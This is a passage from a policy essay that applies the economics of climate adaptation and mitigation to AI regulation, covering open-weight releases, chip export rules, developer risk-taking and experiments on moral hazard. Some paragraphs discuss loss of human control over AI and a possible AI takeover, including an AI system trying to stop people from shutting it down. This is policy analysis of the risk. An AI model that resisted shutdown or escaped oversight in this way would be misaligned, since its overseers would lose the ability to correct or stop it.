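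If adaptation reduces all damage by the same proportion, the second effect can be stronger, in which case mitigation and adaptation are complements. If adaptation instead slows the growth of damage, they are always substitutes. Strand's first case shows that substitution is not inevitable under uncertainty, but Strand takes the level of adaptation as given. When Glanemann lets the policymaker choose that level, the opportunity to adapt delays mitigation.

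Restrictions on AI are easier to reverse than the publication of a model, but lifting them does not give students and companies back the use they would have made of a model during the delay. Governments may also be reluctant to give up new powers. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the United States restricted encryption software and later lifted most of the limits after court rulings and policy changes. They also recall that terrorist attacks with dynamite led to a lasting increase in government surveillance, and they fear that licences for AI models would permanently expand what governments may forbid. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it would keep more of the value of waiting than one with no end date.

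### How far adaptation reaches into AI's harms

Adaptation probably works best against fraud and ordinary software attacks. They happen often, so defenders can learn from them, and most losses are small enough for a bank or an insurer to absorb. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that freely available programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Defenders made these programs a normal part of security work. Still, in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk again.

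Attacks on power grids and other vital systems are harder to absorb, because a single successful attack can harm millions of people. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. These measures can shorten a blackout, but they cannot undo deaths that happen early in it.

Adaptation can reduce the harm from engineered pandemics at several stages. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and screening can block access to some of these. To limit the harm if an attack succeeds, Toner suggests broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment, faster detection, and factories that can quickly increase vaccine production. But these measures have to take effect before the disease has spread widely, and a vaccine that takes six months does not help people who die before it arrives. A government should therefore know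 how fast its response would be before relying on adaptation in place of controls on models that would help attackers.

Job loss is different because money can repair much of the damage. Bernardi and colleagues note that workers could receive more in compensation than they used to earn. They also warn that a major disruption to the labour market could cause mass discontent and political instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. Adaptation therefore has to start early. Adaptation to job loss is also less likely to displace limits on open-weight models, since those limits would do little to stop employers from replacing workers with legally sold AI services.

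The hardest case for adaptation is loss of control over AI systems, which Toner leaves out of the argument. Societies have long experience of technologies that give criminals powerful tools, and have usually adapted to them over time. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help with loss of control, because societies have no experience of machines more intelligent than people.

Toner's objection to permanent limits is that any fixed capability soon becomes cheap. That objection is also weaker here if the main danger comes from the most advanced systems at any given time, because only a few companies can train them. Controls may then be most feasible for this harm, which adaptation reduces least.

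Bernardi and colleagues try to include loss of control. In their scenario, nobody intends harm. Companies, governments and armies hand over more decisions to AI because it seems faster or better, until it makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. At the avoidance stage, regulators could keep AI out of certain roles until trials had proved it trustworthy, as they do with new medicines. At the defence stage, people would have to approve important decisions, auditors would check them, and the law would protect whistleblowers. As a remedy, a government agency could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical positions, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies that harm consumers.

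These measures could reduce the danger while people still have the authority and understanding to enforce them. But Bernardi and colleagues expect AI's work to become harder for people to check, which could make people rely on AI auditors. Removing AI systems also requires an agency that can still overrule them. Ayong Le Kama and Pommeret describe a similar limit, where adaptation helps up to a point and then stops working. Nobody knows where that point is for AI, and Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as illustrations without judging how well they would work.

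### When success against one harm weakens protection against another

A control can be worth keeping because of a harm that adaptation does not reduce, even if the public supports it because of a different harm that adaptation does reduce. If adaptation reduces the second harm, support for the control could fall, and people could lose its protection against the first.

In the example at the start of this section, let D be the damage from fraud and hacking and H the expected damage from loss of control, with H = 0.5. After adaptation gets cheaper, the best level of control is 7/12. A government that considers only fraud and hacking would set control at 1/6 and buy more defences.

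| | Government considers both harms | Government considers only fraud and hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Control, m | 7/12 | 1/6 |
| Adaptation, a | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Damage from fraud and hacking | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Expected damage from loss of control | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Total cost, including both policies | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With these numbers, the mistake doubles the expected damage from loss of control but leaves the damage from fraud and hacking unchanged, so it would not show up in crime statistics.

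Some supporters of controls may have made this mistake more likely. Toner often finds that people who publicly cite hackers and bioterrorists to justify limits on the spread of AI are at least as worried about an AI takeover, and suspects they choose the first argument because it sounds more respectable. If a legislature adopts a control to stop hackers and bioterrorists, better cyber defences and vaccine plans will remove much of its stated purpose, and the supporters' worry about a takeover will be missing from the public record.

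In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan support their case for resilience with examples from cybersecurity and biology, but do not discuss loss of control. Their examples give good reason to doubt that licensing is the best protection against hacking, but cannot show that licensing has no value against other dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably not accept that this leaves a gap, since they argue elsewhere that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do more harm than good. That argument needs separate support, because the record of spam filters and bug bounties does not bear on it.

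The problem arises only for controls that act on both kinds of harm. A rule that chatbots must refuse questions about making viruses does little to prevent loss of control, so a government could relax it after a real improvement in pandemic defences. Testing the most advanced models before release, or limiting who can buy enough chips to train them, may help prevent both harms. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by recording which harms each control is meant to prevent and reviewing the evidence on each harm before relaxing the control.

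Adaptation could also make people more aware of the harms it cannot reduce. The cycle that Bernardi and colleagues recommend includes measuring whether each defence works, and Kapoor and Narayanan want trusted experts to look for gaps in the safeguards by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. If the experts succeed, a government has a stronger reason to keep its controls. Similarly, legislators can see from Anthropic's count of 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws how slowly some defences are improving.

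This can strengthen support for controls only if organisations publish their failures and voters react with concern, rather than taking comfort that somebody is working on the problem. Researchers have tested such reactions for climate policy. Even if both conditions are met, people learn mainly about the harms that a programme covers. A drill may show that engineers need three weeks to restart a power grid, but it reveals little about whether they could shut down an AI system that was trying to stop them.

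## How the trade-off changes when countries act separately

Without a single planner, each government chooses its own mix of mitigation and adaptation, mostly with its own citizens in mind. Emission cuts are a public good because they benefit every country, whoever pays for them, whereas a dyke mostly protects the country that builds it. A government therefore gets nearly all the benefit of its adaptation but only a share of the benefit of its mitigation, which shifts its spending towards adaptation.

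### A game between two countries

Suppose two identical countries would each emit 77 units before any cuts. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. If total emissions are *E* and a country has *a* units of adaptation, it suffers *E*²/2 − *aE* in damage from warming and spends 3*a*²/2 on the adaptation. The numbers are invented, but the damage formula comes from *Adaptation technology and free-riding incentives in international environmental agreements*, by Benchekroun, Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri.

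One more unit of emissions adds E − a to the damage in each country. A government that counts only the damage in its own country cuts emissions until q = E − a. If the two governments planned together, they would count the damage in both countries and cut until q = 2(E − a). Either way, adaptation is worth buying until 3a = E.

| | Joint plan | Separate decisions | Separate decisions, adaptation first |
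|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cut per country | 56 | 44 | 42 |
| Adaptation per country | 14 | 22 | 28 |
| Total emissions | 42 | 66 | 70 |
| Remaining damage per country | 294 | 726 | 490 |
| Total cost per country | 2,156 | 2,420 | 2,548 |

When the countries decide separately (second column), each buys 57% more adaptation than in the joint plan and cuts emissions by about a fifth less. This is the right amount of adaptation for the emissions they face, and it is too high only because emissions are too high. An official who audited only the dykes would therefore find nothing wrong.

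In the last column, countries adapt before anyone decides on emissions. Zehaie (2009), in *The Timing and Strategic Role of Self-Protection*, showed that a country can gain an advantage this way. Once it has built its dykes, it has less reason to cut emissions, and its neighbour, knowing this, has to make up part of the difference. In the example, a country that starts with three extra units of adaptation later cuts its emissions by two units less, and its neighbour cuts by one unit more. But when both countries do this, each ends up with 28 units of adaptation, although emissions of 70 would justify only about 23, and both are worse off than if neither had tried. The remaining damage falls from 726 to 490, but the extra adaptation costs more than it saves.

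Zehaie found that countries have a stronger incentive to adapt first when they cooperate only on emission cuts, and that a treaty of this kind may even make pollution worse. This probably depends on how the treaty divides the cuts. In the example, if the two countries agreed to minimise their joint cost, they would always make equal cuts, and neither could gain by building dykes early.

A country can avoid future emissions cuts by adapting early, but also by neglecting investment in technology that makes cuts cheaper, such as new power grids. *Investment and Adaptation as Commitment Devices in Climate Politics* (Heuson, Peters and colleagues, 2013) considers both. A country that neglects this investment can later say truthfully that large cuts would cost it too much. When the countries are similar enough, early adaptation strengthens this effect, so the world cuts less and pays more in total.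 The same could happen with AI if a government spent heavily on protecting its own networks but never hired anyone able to test models.

All this depends on governments choosing adaptation before mitigation. If they choose mitigation first, or both at once, adaptation gives them no such advantage. Governments can build sea walls and other long-lived defences before they decide on mitigation, but evacuation plans and new crops usually come later. The theory also assumes that governments reason several moves ahead, which laboratory games with real players can test.

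### When the countries differ

If adaptation becomes a fifth cheaper in one of the two countries, and both again choose their emissions cuts and adaptation simultaneously, that country's cut falls from 44 units to 40. Its neighbour raises its cut from 44 to 46, but total emissions still rise from 66 to 68. The first country's total cost falls by 11%, and its neighbour's rises by 8%. Ebert and Welsch's *Adaptation and Mitigation in Global Pollution Problems* reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, in which one country's better capacity to adapt raises emissions and does not necessarily benefit both countries.

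A region's wealth also affects the trade-off. In *To mitigate or to adapt*, Buob and Stephan (2011) treat the two policies as perfect substitutes for protection and have regions choose mitigation first. If global mitigation makes adaptation cheaper, rich regions invest in both while poor regions only mitigate. This result fits poorly with climate diplomacy, where many poorer countries have asked for about half of the Green Climate Fund, a United Nations fund for developing countries, to go to adaptation. The model assumes that emission cuts and dykes protect people equally well, which is hard to accept for a country that is already flooding.

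### Larger treaties and higher emissions

There is no world government to force a country to sign a climate treaty or stay in it. Economists call a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Stable treaties tend to have few members, because a country that leaves still benefits from the emissions cuts the others make.

Adaptation can make leaving a treaty less attractive. If the example has three identical countries and all have signed, leaving saves a country 1,186 when adaptation is impossible, but only 962 when it is available. With adaptation, the treaty requires smaller cuts, so a country saves less by avoiding them, and the remaining members let emissions rise further after it leaves. Benchekroun and colleagues also include a fixed penalty for staying outside, such as a trade tariff. The table shows the results at three levels of that penalty.

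| Penalty for staying outside | Emissions without adaptation | Emissions with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 39 (two countries sign) | 53 (two sign) |
| 1,000 | 39 (two sign) | 33 (all three sign) |
| 1,200 | 23 (all three sign) | 33 (all three sign) |

In the middle row, adaptation leads the third country to sign the treaty, and emissions fall. In the other rows, it does not change who signs, and emissions rise because every country has less to fear from them. So a larger treaty can more than make up for the weaker cuts, but only if the penalty is in the range where adaptation changes whether the third country signs.

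Benchekroun and colleagues prove that cheaper adaptation always makes countries less inclined to leave a treaty that includes every country. It can also increase the gains from cooperation, they find, whereas earlier research had found that large treaties survive only when they achieve little. They warn that the result may not hold when adaptation comes before mitigation, for the reason Zehaie gave. *International environmental agreements in the presence of adaptation* (Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri, 2011) finds that more effective adaptation allows larger stable treaties, which may lower global emissions. Lazkano, Marrouch and Nkuiya (2016) find that when adaptation costs differ between countries, adaptation can strengthen or weaken the temptation to free ride.

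A second mechanism could make the effect larger. Normally, when one country cuts emissions, others cut less. But Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques show that adaptation can reverse this (*Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, 2016). If a neighbour's cuts make a country's dykes less necessary, the country builds fewer of them, which makes its own emission cuts more valuable. When this effect is strong enough, countries respond to one another's cuts by cutting more, which makes a large treaty easier to sustain.

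Their simulations suggest that a big improvement is rare. In one set of 2,620 runs with ten countries, all of which met the condition for matching, all ten countries joined the treaty with adaptation in only four runs. In the other 2,616, the treaty had three members, the same as without adaptation. When the condition wasn't met, adaptation could make treaties smaller. In every set of runs, adaptation lowered total mitigation on average, but the world was better off overall because it had a second way to limit damage.

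In *Dikes versus Windmills*, Barrett (2021) lets countries choose both whether to cut emissions and whether to adapt, and concedes that the model offers no neat solution. Winkler's (2023) review, *On the Relationship between Adaptation and Mitigation*, reports that adaptation may increase membership of climate agreements in Barrett's model and in that of Benchekroun and colleagues, but raises overall emissions compared with a world where nobody can adapt. Membership is therefore a poor measure of whether adaptation has helped.

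### Paying for another country's defences

A rich country could also pay for adaptation in a poor one. Winkler asks when this would be in the rich country's own interest. In the model, the rich country, North, first decides how much to spend on protecting the poor country, South, which cannot afford to protect itself. Both countries then choose their emissions. South can benefit North only by emitting less, so North gains only if its spending leads South to cut emissions by enough to outweigh the cost.

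Ordinary adaptation has the opposite effect, because a better-protected South has less reason to limit its emissions. South's emissions fall only if the project also reduces what South gains from another unit of emissions, and by more than it reduces the damage from that unit. Winkler suggests that a large dam might qualify, since it protects against floods and drought and also replaces fossil fuels with hydropower. Crops suited to a warmer climate would not, because they hardly change what South gains from emissions. Air conditioning could even increase that gain.

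Winkler thinks this helps to explain why the Green Climate Fund has struggled to raise money. It also suggests a solution, funding adaptation and mitigation projects as a package. The model leaves out generosity, but Winkler sees no evidence that rich countries are generous enough to pay for adaptation unconditionally. Trade and migration could give North other reasons to help, but when Winkler includes them, South's emissions still have to fall for North to help, unless the other benefits alone cover the cost.

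Ikefuji, Magnus and Sakamoto (2014), in *Adaptation for Mitigation*, are more hopeful. In their model, pollution damages not only production but also human capital, meaning people's health and skills. Aid that protects human capital has three effects on South:

- South has less to fear from pollution, so it has less reason to cut.
- It later has more skilled workers, some of whom it can employ to clean up pollution.
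- Because it has more human capital to lose, it has more reason to prevent the pollution that would slow its growth.

If the aid protects people well enough and pollution is already high, the last two effects outweigh the others and emissions fall in both regions. Less effective aid may raise pollution at first and reduce it later, and weak aid raises it throughout. South always gains from the aid. North gains if the aid is effective enough, and the richer North is, the less effective the aid has to be.

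The hopeful result assumes that, in the long run, extra workers let South clean up more pollution without using more of the polluting input. In a real economy, a larger and healthier workforce would probably also run more factories and drive more cars. Winkler calls the setup very specific and expects few projects to meet the condition. In both papers, however, North has a reason to pay only if South ends up polluting less.

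For AI, this suggests pairing protection with help on controls. A rich country that trains security engineers for foreign hospitals also gives the foreign government staff who could later test models or enforce release rules. North may have more reason to pay for such defences than for dykes, since criminals can use a hacked computer in one country to attack another. Better defences abroad could therefore benefit North even if the other country never changed its AI policy.

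### How one release can undo everyone's restraint

Emissions cuts add up across countries, so if one country abandons its climate policy, the other countries' cuts still prevent some warming. Bayramoglu and colleagues mention an alternative, in which the weakest contribution determines what everyone gets. Open-weight models are closer to this second case. If four countries keep a dangerous model closed and a fifth publishes an equally capable one, criminals everywhere can use it, and the other four have done little more than delay this. The level of control then depends on the least restrictive developer that can build such a model.

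This changes the effect of adaptation. Suppose each of five countries could publish a model that would bring it $10 billion but do $15 billion of damage to every country, including itself. None would publish, even without a treaty, because a country that did would lose $5 billion overall from its own decision. By contrast, a country that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from the others' cuts.

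Suppose one country improves its defences until the model would cause it only $8 billion of damage. It would then gain $2 billion by publishing, and the other four would lose a total of $60 billion. If the problem were emissions, the other four could offset part of the change by cutting more themselves. More restraint would not help them against a published model, so they would have to buy their own defences or persuade the fifth country not to publish. A payment of slightly more than $2 billion would be enough to persuade it, though other countries might then ask for the same.

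For open-weight models, the average level of protection across countries matters less than the level in the best-protected country that can build them. If five countries all have moderate defences, each still has a reason for restraint. But if one has excellent defences and the other four have none, that country has less reason to hold back, and the control can fail for all five if it releases a model.

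The comparison with greenhouse gases has limits. A weaker or less reliable model may do less harm, and a country that delays publishing a model by a year gives others a year to prepare. Where companies keep models on their own servers, misuse adds up across providers to some extent, since each refusal leaves criminals with one fewer option. Harm from open weights also depends on a few developers, whereas billions of people emit greenhouse gases, so negotiators may need far fewer signatures.

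### Defences that cross borders

Some adaptation is itself a public good. *Beyond borders*, an opinion paper on climate policy, argues that the saying "adaptation is local" is no longer true, because the effects of warming cross borders. The saying is even less true of much adaptation to AI. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in a widely used program, anyone in the world can install the new version. A laboratory that detects an engineered virus early gives every country more time to respond.

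For these defences, the two-country game no longer predicts too much adaptation. A government that pays for a repair counts only the benefit at home, so it spends too little on repairs as well as on controls. For example, many profitable companies rely on the work of the unpaid maintainers who were struggling with Anthropic's bug reports. Winkler notes that adaptation that protects both the funder and the recipient is indistinguishable from mitigation, in that both countries gain from it.

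Shared defences also give no country an advantage over its neighbours. In the five-country example, suppose a common repair reduced the damage from $15 billion to $8 billion in each country. Any one of them would then gain $2 billion by publishing, while the other four would lose a total of $32 billion instead of $60 billion. Publication benefits the five countries as a group only if damage is below $2 billion each, but a country that decides alone will publish whenever its own damage is below $10 billion. If better defences bring the damage down to between those two figures, they lead to a release that the countries would have rejected together.

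A government that wants resilience without weakening international restraint therefore has a reason to begin with defences that everyone can use, such as patches for common software and open outbreak data. It will also need a secure network for its own ministries, but other countries can't use that.

### When safer methods lead to bolder developers

Competing companies can respond to protection in the same way as competing countries. Robert Trager and colleagues (2022) studied AI developers who must trade safety against performance. A technical advance that makes a given level of performance safer also reduces the drawbacks of pursuing more performance. Developers may then take more risk, which offsets part of the safety gain, and under some conditions total risk rises.

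Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and this chance rises with the square of the model's power. A new safety technique halves the chance at any level of power. If the developer changes nothing else, the chance falls to 0.5%. If the developer also makes the model 41% more powerful, the chance returns to about 1%, and if it doubles the model's power, the chance rises to 2%. The developer might prefer to double the power, because it keeps the profits from a better model while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

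These safety techniques change the AI system, so they are controls, not adaptation. But adaptation could have the same effect on developers. If banks become better at stopping fraud, the developer of a model that criminals misuse faces fewer complaints and lawsuits, and can release a riskier version sooner. Developers would take on less extra risk if they had to pay for harm to strangers, or if regulators set the acceptable level of risk and not just the methods companies must use. The theory shows that safety gains can backfire, but measuring how often they do would require data on how developers' decisions change afterward.

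### What coordination looks like at the end of 2026

The United States has tried to slow some foreign developers without their agreement. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's chips remotely in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

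The rule might delay open-weight models in particular. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its leading models. It expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Defenders would then have more time to prepare for each new model.

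In terms of the five-country example, the rule is meant to reduce the number of countries that could publish the model. It gives China no new reason for restraint, and China may respond by making more of its own chips. It also does not limit American developers, so the United States could still publish the model. A treaty could bind both countries, but each would first have to believe that the other would comply.

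On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers themselves agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

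Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but criticised the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argues that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because that can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. AI companies have not yet agreed on a measure comparable to the tonnes of carbon dioxide that climate negotiators can count.

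Such an agreement could be easier to sustain than a climate treaty in one respect. When a leading AI company slows down, its rivals are under less pressure to hurry, so restraint by one may encourage restraint by others, whereas a country that cuts emissions gives its neighbours slightly less reason to do so. But a company outside the agreement could gain customers while the members waited, and if it published an equally capable model, the limits would not protect anyone from misuse of that model.

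How adaptation affects the limits would depend on what counts as an adequate safeguard. If developers could cite society's defences as well as their own, better defences would let them pass each limit sooner. That would be reasonable if the defences worked in every country the model could reach. A developer that cited only its home country's defences would be ignoring the risk to other countries, as a well-protected country does when it publishes despite the risk to its neighbours.

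## Experiments on whether adaptation weakens support for mitigation

A government may also relax its controls too far because its voters misjudge the danger at home. According to the moral-hazard hypothesis, adaptation could mislead voters because people who hear about a protective measure expect it to work, feel safer and then support less prevention. Any of these steps can fail. A voter may doubt that a sea wall will hold, or may want a carbon tax for other reasons, such as cleaner air.

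A rival hypothesis is that learning about adaptation strengthens support for mitigation. An article in The Conversation gives the example of Miami, which was spending an estimated $400 million to $500 million on raising streets that often flood and on other measures against the rising sea. A resident who learns this may feel safer, but may also conclude from the amount spent that the danger is real and close, and so want deeper cuts in emissions.

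Both reactions could happen in the same city. If the news leads ten in every hundred voters to stop supporting a carbon tax and ten others to start, an experiment that measures only average support will show no effect.

### Reading about adaptation

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues tested the two hypotheses, which they call risk compensation and risk salience, in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015). Participants read one of three versions of a news article, which presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, cut emissions or protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher political priority than moderates who read the other versions, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce these results, but neither experiment provided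 evidence that reading about adaptation reduces support for mitigation.

Support for the subsidy is hard to interpret because the subsidy would pay for the same technology that the article had just presented as adaptation. The moderates may just have wanted to protect farms from drought. The higher priority they gave to climate change is better evidence for risk salience, but it appeared only once and in one political group.

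Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, ran an online experiment with 2,000 participants to test whether information about the cost of adapting changes support for mitigation, using higher petrol taxes as the example. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, count it among several studies that favour risk salience. In another, by Evans and colleagues, people who answered questions about sea-level rise and local adaptation became more willing to cut their own emissions. The questions mentioned both the danger and the protection, so either could have caused the change.

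Urban and colleagues came closest to a systematic replication, with five experiments in four countries. In two of them, thinking about adaptation first made people's attitudes to mitigation more favorable. Thinking about mitigation first did not change their attitudes to adaptation.

Byfuglien and colleagues ran an experiment with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers in 2023. It concerned cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One group watched a 90-second video about how cover crops could make their farms more resilient to climate change. A second group watched a video about how the same crops could help limit climate change, and a control group watched no video. Afterwards, 75% of the adaptation group supported a national agreement to cut farm emissions, compared with 66% of the mitigation group and 54% of the control group.

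The adaptation message may have raised support by much less than the 21 percentage points observed, which would make the result weaker evidence against moral hazard. The difference between the two videos was not statistically significant, so any reminder of climate change might have had a similar effect. The groups also differed a little from the start. After the videos, average support on a seven-point scale was 4.92 in the adaptation group and 4.47 in the control group. Before the videos, a question about an earlier version of the agreement had produced averages of 4.8 and 4.5. That earlier gap could easily be due to chance, but it was about two thirds as large as the later one.

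The adaptation video made farmers more concerned about the local effects of climate change, as the risk-salience hypothesis predicts. But the increase in support came mainly from farmers who already favoured the policy, and the video did not persuade those who had strongly opposed it.

The researchers then checked government records to see who applied for a cover-crop subsidy that autumn. In the survey, 49% had said they intended to apply, but only 15.8% did, which shows how far survey answers can be from later behavior. The application rate was almost the same in all three groups. However, cover crops both store carbon and protect a farm against bad weather, so an application counts as both mitigation and adaptation, and the records provide little evidence on whether one displaces the other.

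Ordinary opinion polls are of limited use for testing whether adaptation weakens support for mitigation. Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* that most large polls concentrate on mitigation. Even a poll that covered both would not settle the question, because people who worry about the climate tend to want more of both.

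### Games with money at stake

Participants in most surveys can support mitigation without paying for it, but economic games can make them pay. In *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2009) put students at the University of Cape Town into groups of four and told each to act as a country's policymaker. Players each began with 100 units of money and a separate climate budget, which they had to spend entirely on mitigation or entirely on adaptation.

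If nobody chose mitigation, a disaster was certain. Each player who chose it made the disaster 17.5 percentage points less likely for all four. A player who chose adaptation reduced their own loss in a disaster from 80 units to 42 but did not change the odds. The table shows what a player would have left on average.

| Other players who mitigate | If the player adapts | If the player mitigates |
|---|---|---|
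| 0 | 58 | 34 |
| 1 | 65 | 48 |
| 2 | 73 | 62 |
| 3 | 80 | 76 |

A player does better by adapting, whatever the others do. Yet the four players average 76 if everyone mitigates and only 58 if everyone adapts. Countries face the same conflict when dykes protect only the country that builds them.

Hasson and colleagues also ran a version in which disasters were 50% more costly. The share of players who chose mitigation did not change significantly. The costlier disaster raised the gains from adapting alone and from mitigating together in the same proportion, so a player who compared the two had no new reason to switch. The result therefore does not mean that people ignore danger. Trust in other people played an important part in cooperation.

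The game also cannot show whether the option to adapt crowds out mitigation. Adaptation was available in every version, and players could not combine it with mitigation. A test of crowding out would need a comparison group that could not adapt.

Another game casts some doubt on the rival hypothesis. In their 2024 book *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline describe a laboratory game in which groups of four could pay to prevent a disaster without knowing how much prevention would cost. The researchers told them how much each would lose in the disaster and that this loss was unrelated to the cost of prevention. Players who faced a larger loss still assumed that prevention would cost more.

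They also contributed more, which is consistent with risk salience. But outside the laboratory, a voter who believes prevention is extremely expensive may decide it is hopeless. News of a huge bill for sea walls could then make climate change seem more serious but emission cuts less affordable. Andrews and colleagues therefore advise politicians to explain both that a danger is urgent and that people can still prevent it.

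### Solar geoengineering

Researchers have tested moral hazard more directly with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, for example with particles sprayed high into the atmosphere. Like adaptation, it could reduce the harm from a given amount of greenhouse gas, so critics fear that people will see it as a substitute for cutting emissions.

*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk 2016) tested whether learning about aerosol injection changed how many carbon offsets 658 people in Germany bought. Everyone read a basic text about climate change and received €10, which they could keep or spend on offsets that cost €1 each and paid for a cut of 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. People who also read about aerosol injection bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 among those who read only the basic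 text. A third group read extra material about the effects of climate change and bought 4.22, which suggests that a longer text alone does not explain the difference.

In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (2021), Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues asked 1,571 US adults how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among those who had read about geoengineering and 65.5% among those who had not.

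Neither of these simple differences is statistically significant. Adjusting for participants' other answers makes both significant, at about 0.8 extra offsets in Germany and 3.5 percentage points in the United States. But participants gave some of those answers, including their views on whether offsets or the tax would work, after reading about geoengineering. If the reading changed those views, the adjustment could distort the result. The German study also left out 604 of the 1,262 people who completed it, mostly because they finished too quickly or answered "don't know" to an important question.

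The unadjusted figures still rule out a large crowding-out effect. The 95% confidence interval for the German experiment runs from a fall of 0.1 offsets to a rise of 1.3. The American interval runs from a fall of about one percentage point, which would matter only in a very close vote, to a rise of about eight.

Among Americans with egalitarian views, support for the tax was six points higher after reading about geoengineering, but it did not change among those who prefer a more hierarchical society. Cherry and colleagues also cite two studies that did find crowding out. Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering reduced support for emission cuts when the text presented it as a major solution to climate change. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that learning about machines and other methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air could reduce support for mitigation policies.

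How the protection is described may therefore matter more than whether people have heard of it. Merk's text covered risks as well as benefits. An advertisement or a minister's speech would probably leave the risks out, so experiments with balanced texts may underestimate moral hazard in politics.

Group games have produced results in the same direction as the surveys. In Cherry's *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, players invested more in mitigation on average when they also had the option of geoengineering. Unlike the Cape Town game, this experiment compared groups with and without a second way to protect themselves.

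But geoengineering is an imperfect guide to adaptation, because many people are afraid of it. Merk thinks participants bought more offsets partly to avoid a future in which somebody sprays the particles. Few people fear dykes enough to cut their emissions to avoid them. Geoengineering would also change the climate for everyone, whereas a dyke protects one stretch of coast, and its owners can see whether it works.

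Like the dyke, most adaptation to AI, such as spam filters and vaccine stockpiles, is unlikely to frighten many voters into supporting controls. But if protection against AI-enabled fraud meant that everyone had to show a passport to open an email account, for example, people who disliked the idea might prefer tighter limits on the models.

### What politicians expect voters to do

Moral hazard could affect policy even if voters are not prone to it, because politicians may expect them to be. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews and colleagues, 2022) introduced a game to test this. Four citizens have 100 tokens each, worth one cent apiece, and will lose everything in a disaster unless they contribute 160 tokens between them. A fifth player, the policymaker, has 60 tokens at stake and cannot contribute, but can use geoengineering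 for free.

Geoengineering prevents the disaster with a probability of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and only the policymaker knows which. The citizens learn whether the policymaker has used it and then decide how much to contribute.

The citizens contributed about the same either way, although contributing less would have earned them more on average if geoengineering was likely enough to work. Suppose the other three citizens contribute 40 tokens each. A citizen who also contributes 40 is sure to keep 60, while one who contributes nothing keeps 100 if geoengineering works and loses everything if it fails. Contributing nothing earns more on average if the chance of success is above 60%. The citizens did not know the chance, but the five possibilities averaged 50%, so they were right to keep contributing.

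In a second version, half of the citizens were not told the possible odds, so they could be as optimistic as they liked. They still did not contribute less when the policymaker used geoengineering. Contributions were around 50 tokens each in every group, and only slightly higher in groups that had never heard of geoengineering.

The policymakers did not trust the citizens to behave this way. When geoengineering was most likely to work, 99% of policymakers used it, but when it was least likely to work, only 39% did, even though it was free and could do no harm. Their caution makes sense if they expected moral hazard. Suppose a policymaker thinks the citizens have a 90% chance of raising the 160 tokens without geoengineering but only a 70% chance with it. If geoengineering has a 10% chance of success, using it lowers the group's chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 73%, but if it has a 90%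 chance of success, using it raises the group's chance to 97%.

In AI policy, a legislator who favours limits on open-weight models might vote against money for hospital security for fear of making voters complacent. If voters would have supported the limits anyway, hospitals lose protection without any increase in support for the limits. The game probably exaggerates this danger, since real protection costs money and there are often good reasons to reject it. The policymakers in the game were also online volunteers with 60 cents at stake, and experienced politicians may predict voters better or worse than they did.

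### A short text and years of spending

Most of these experiments measure what people say or do within minutes of reading a text. A resilience programme may last for decades, and its effect on opinion could change in that time. Risk salience depends on news that makes people think about a danger. After a dyke has kept a town dry for 20 years, its residents may rarely think about floods and have good reason to feel safe. A one-off experiment may therefore be more likely to detect the initial alarm than the later complacency.

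The survey experiments also test how people respond to hearing about protection, which may differ from how they respond to having it. If a dyke works, lower support for emission cuts may be a reasonable response, and is a mistake only if support falls by more than the protection justifies. None of the experiments compares people's reactions with the true effect of the measure, so even if support had fallen, they could not have shown whether the fall was justified.

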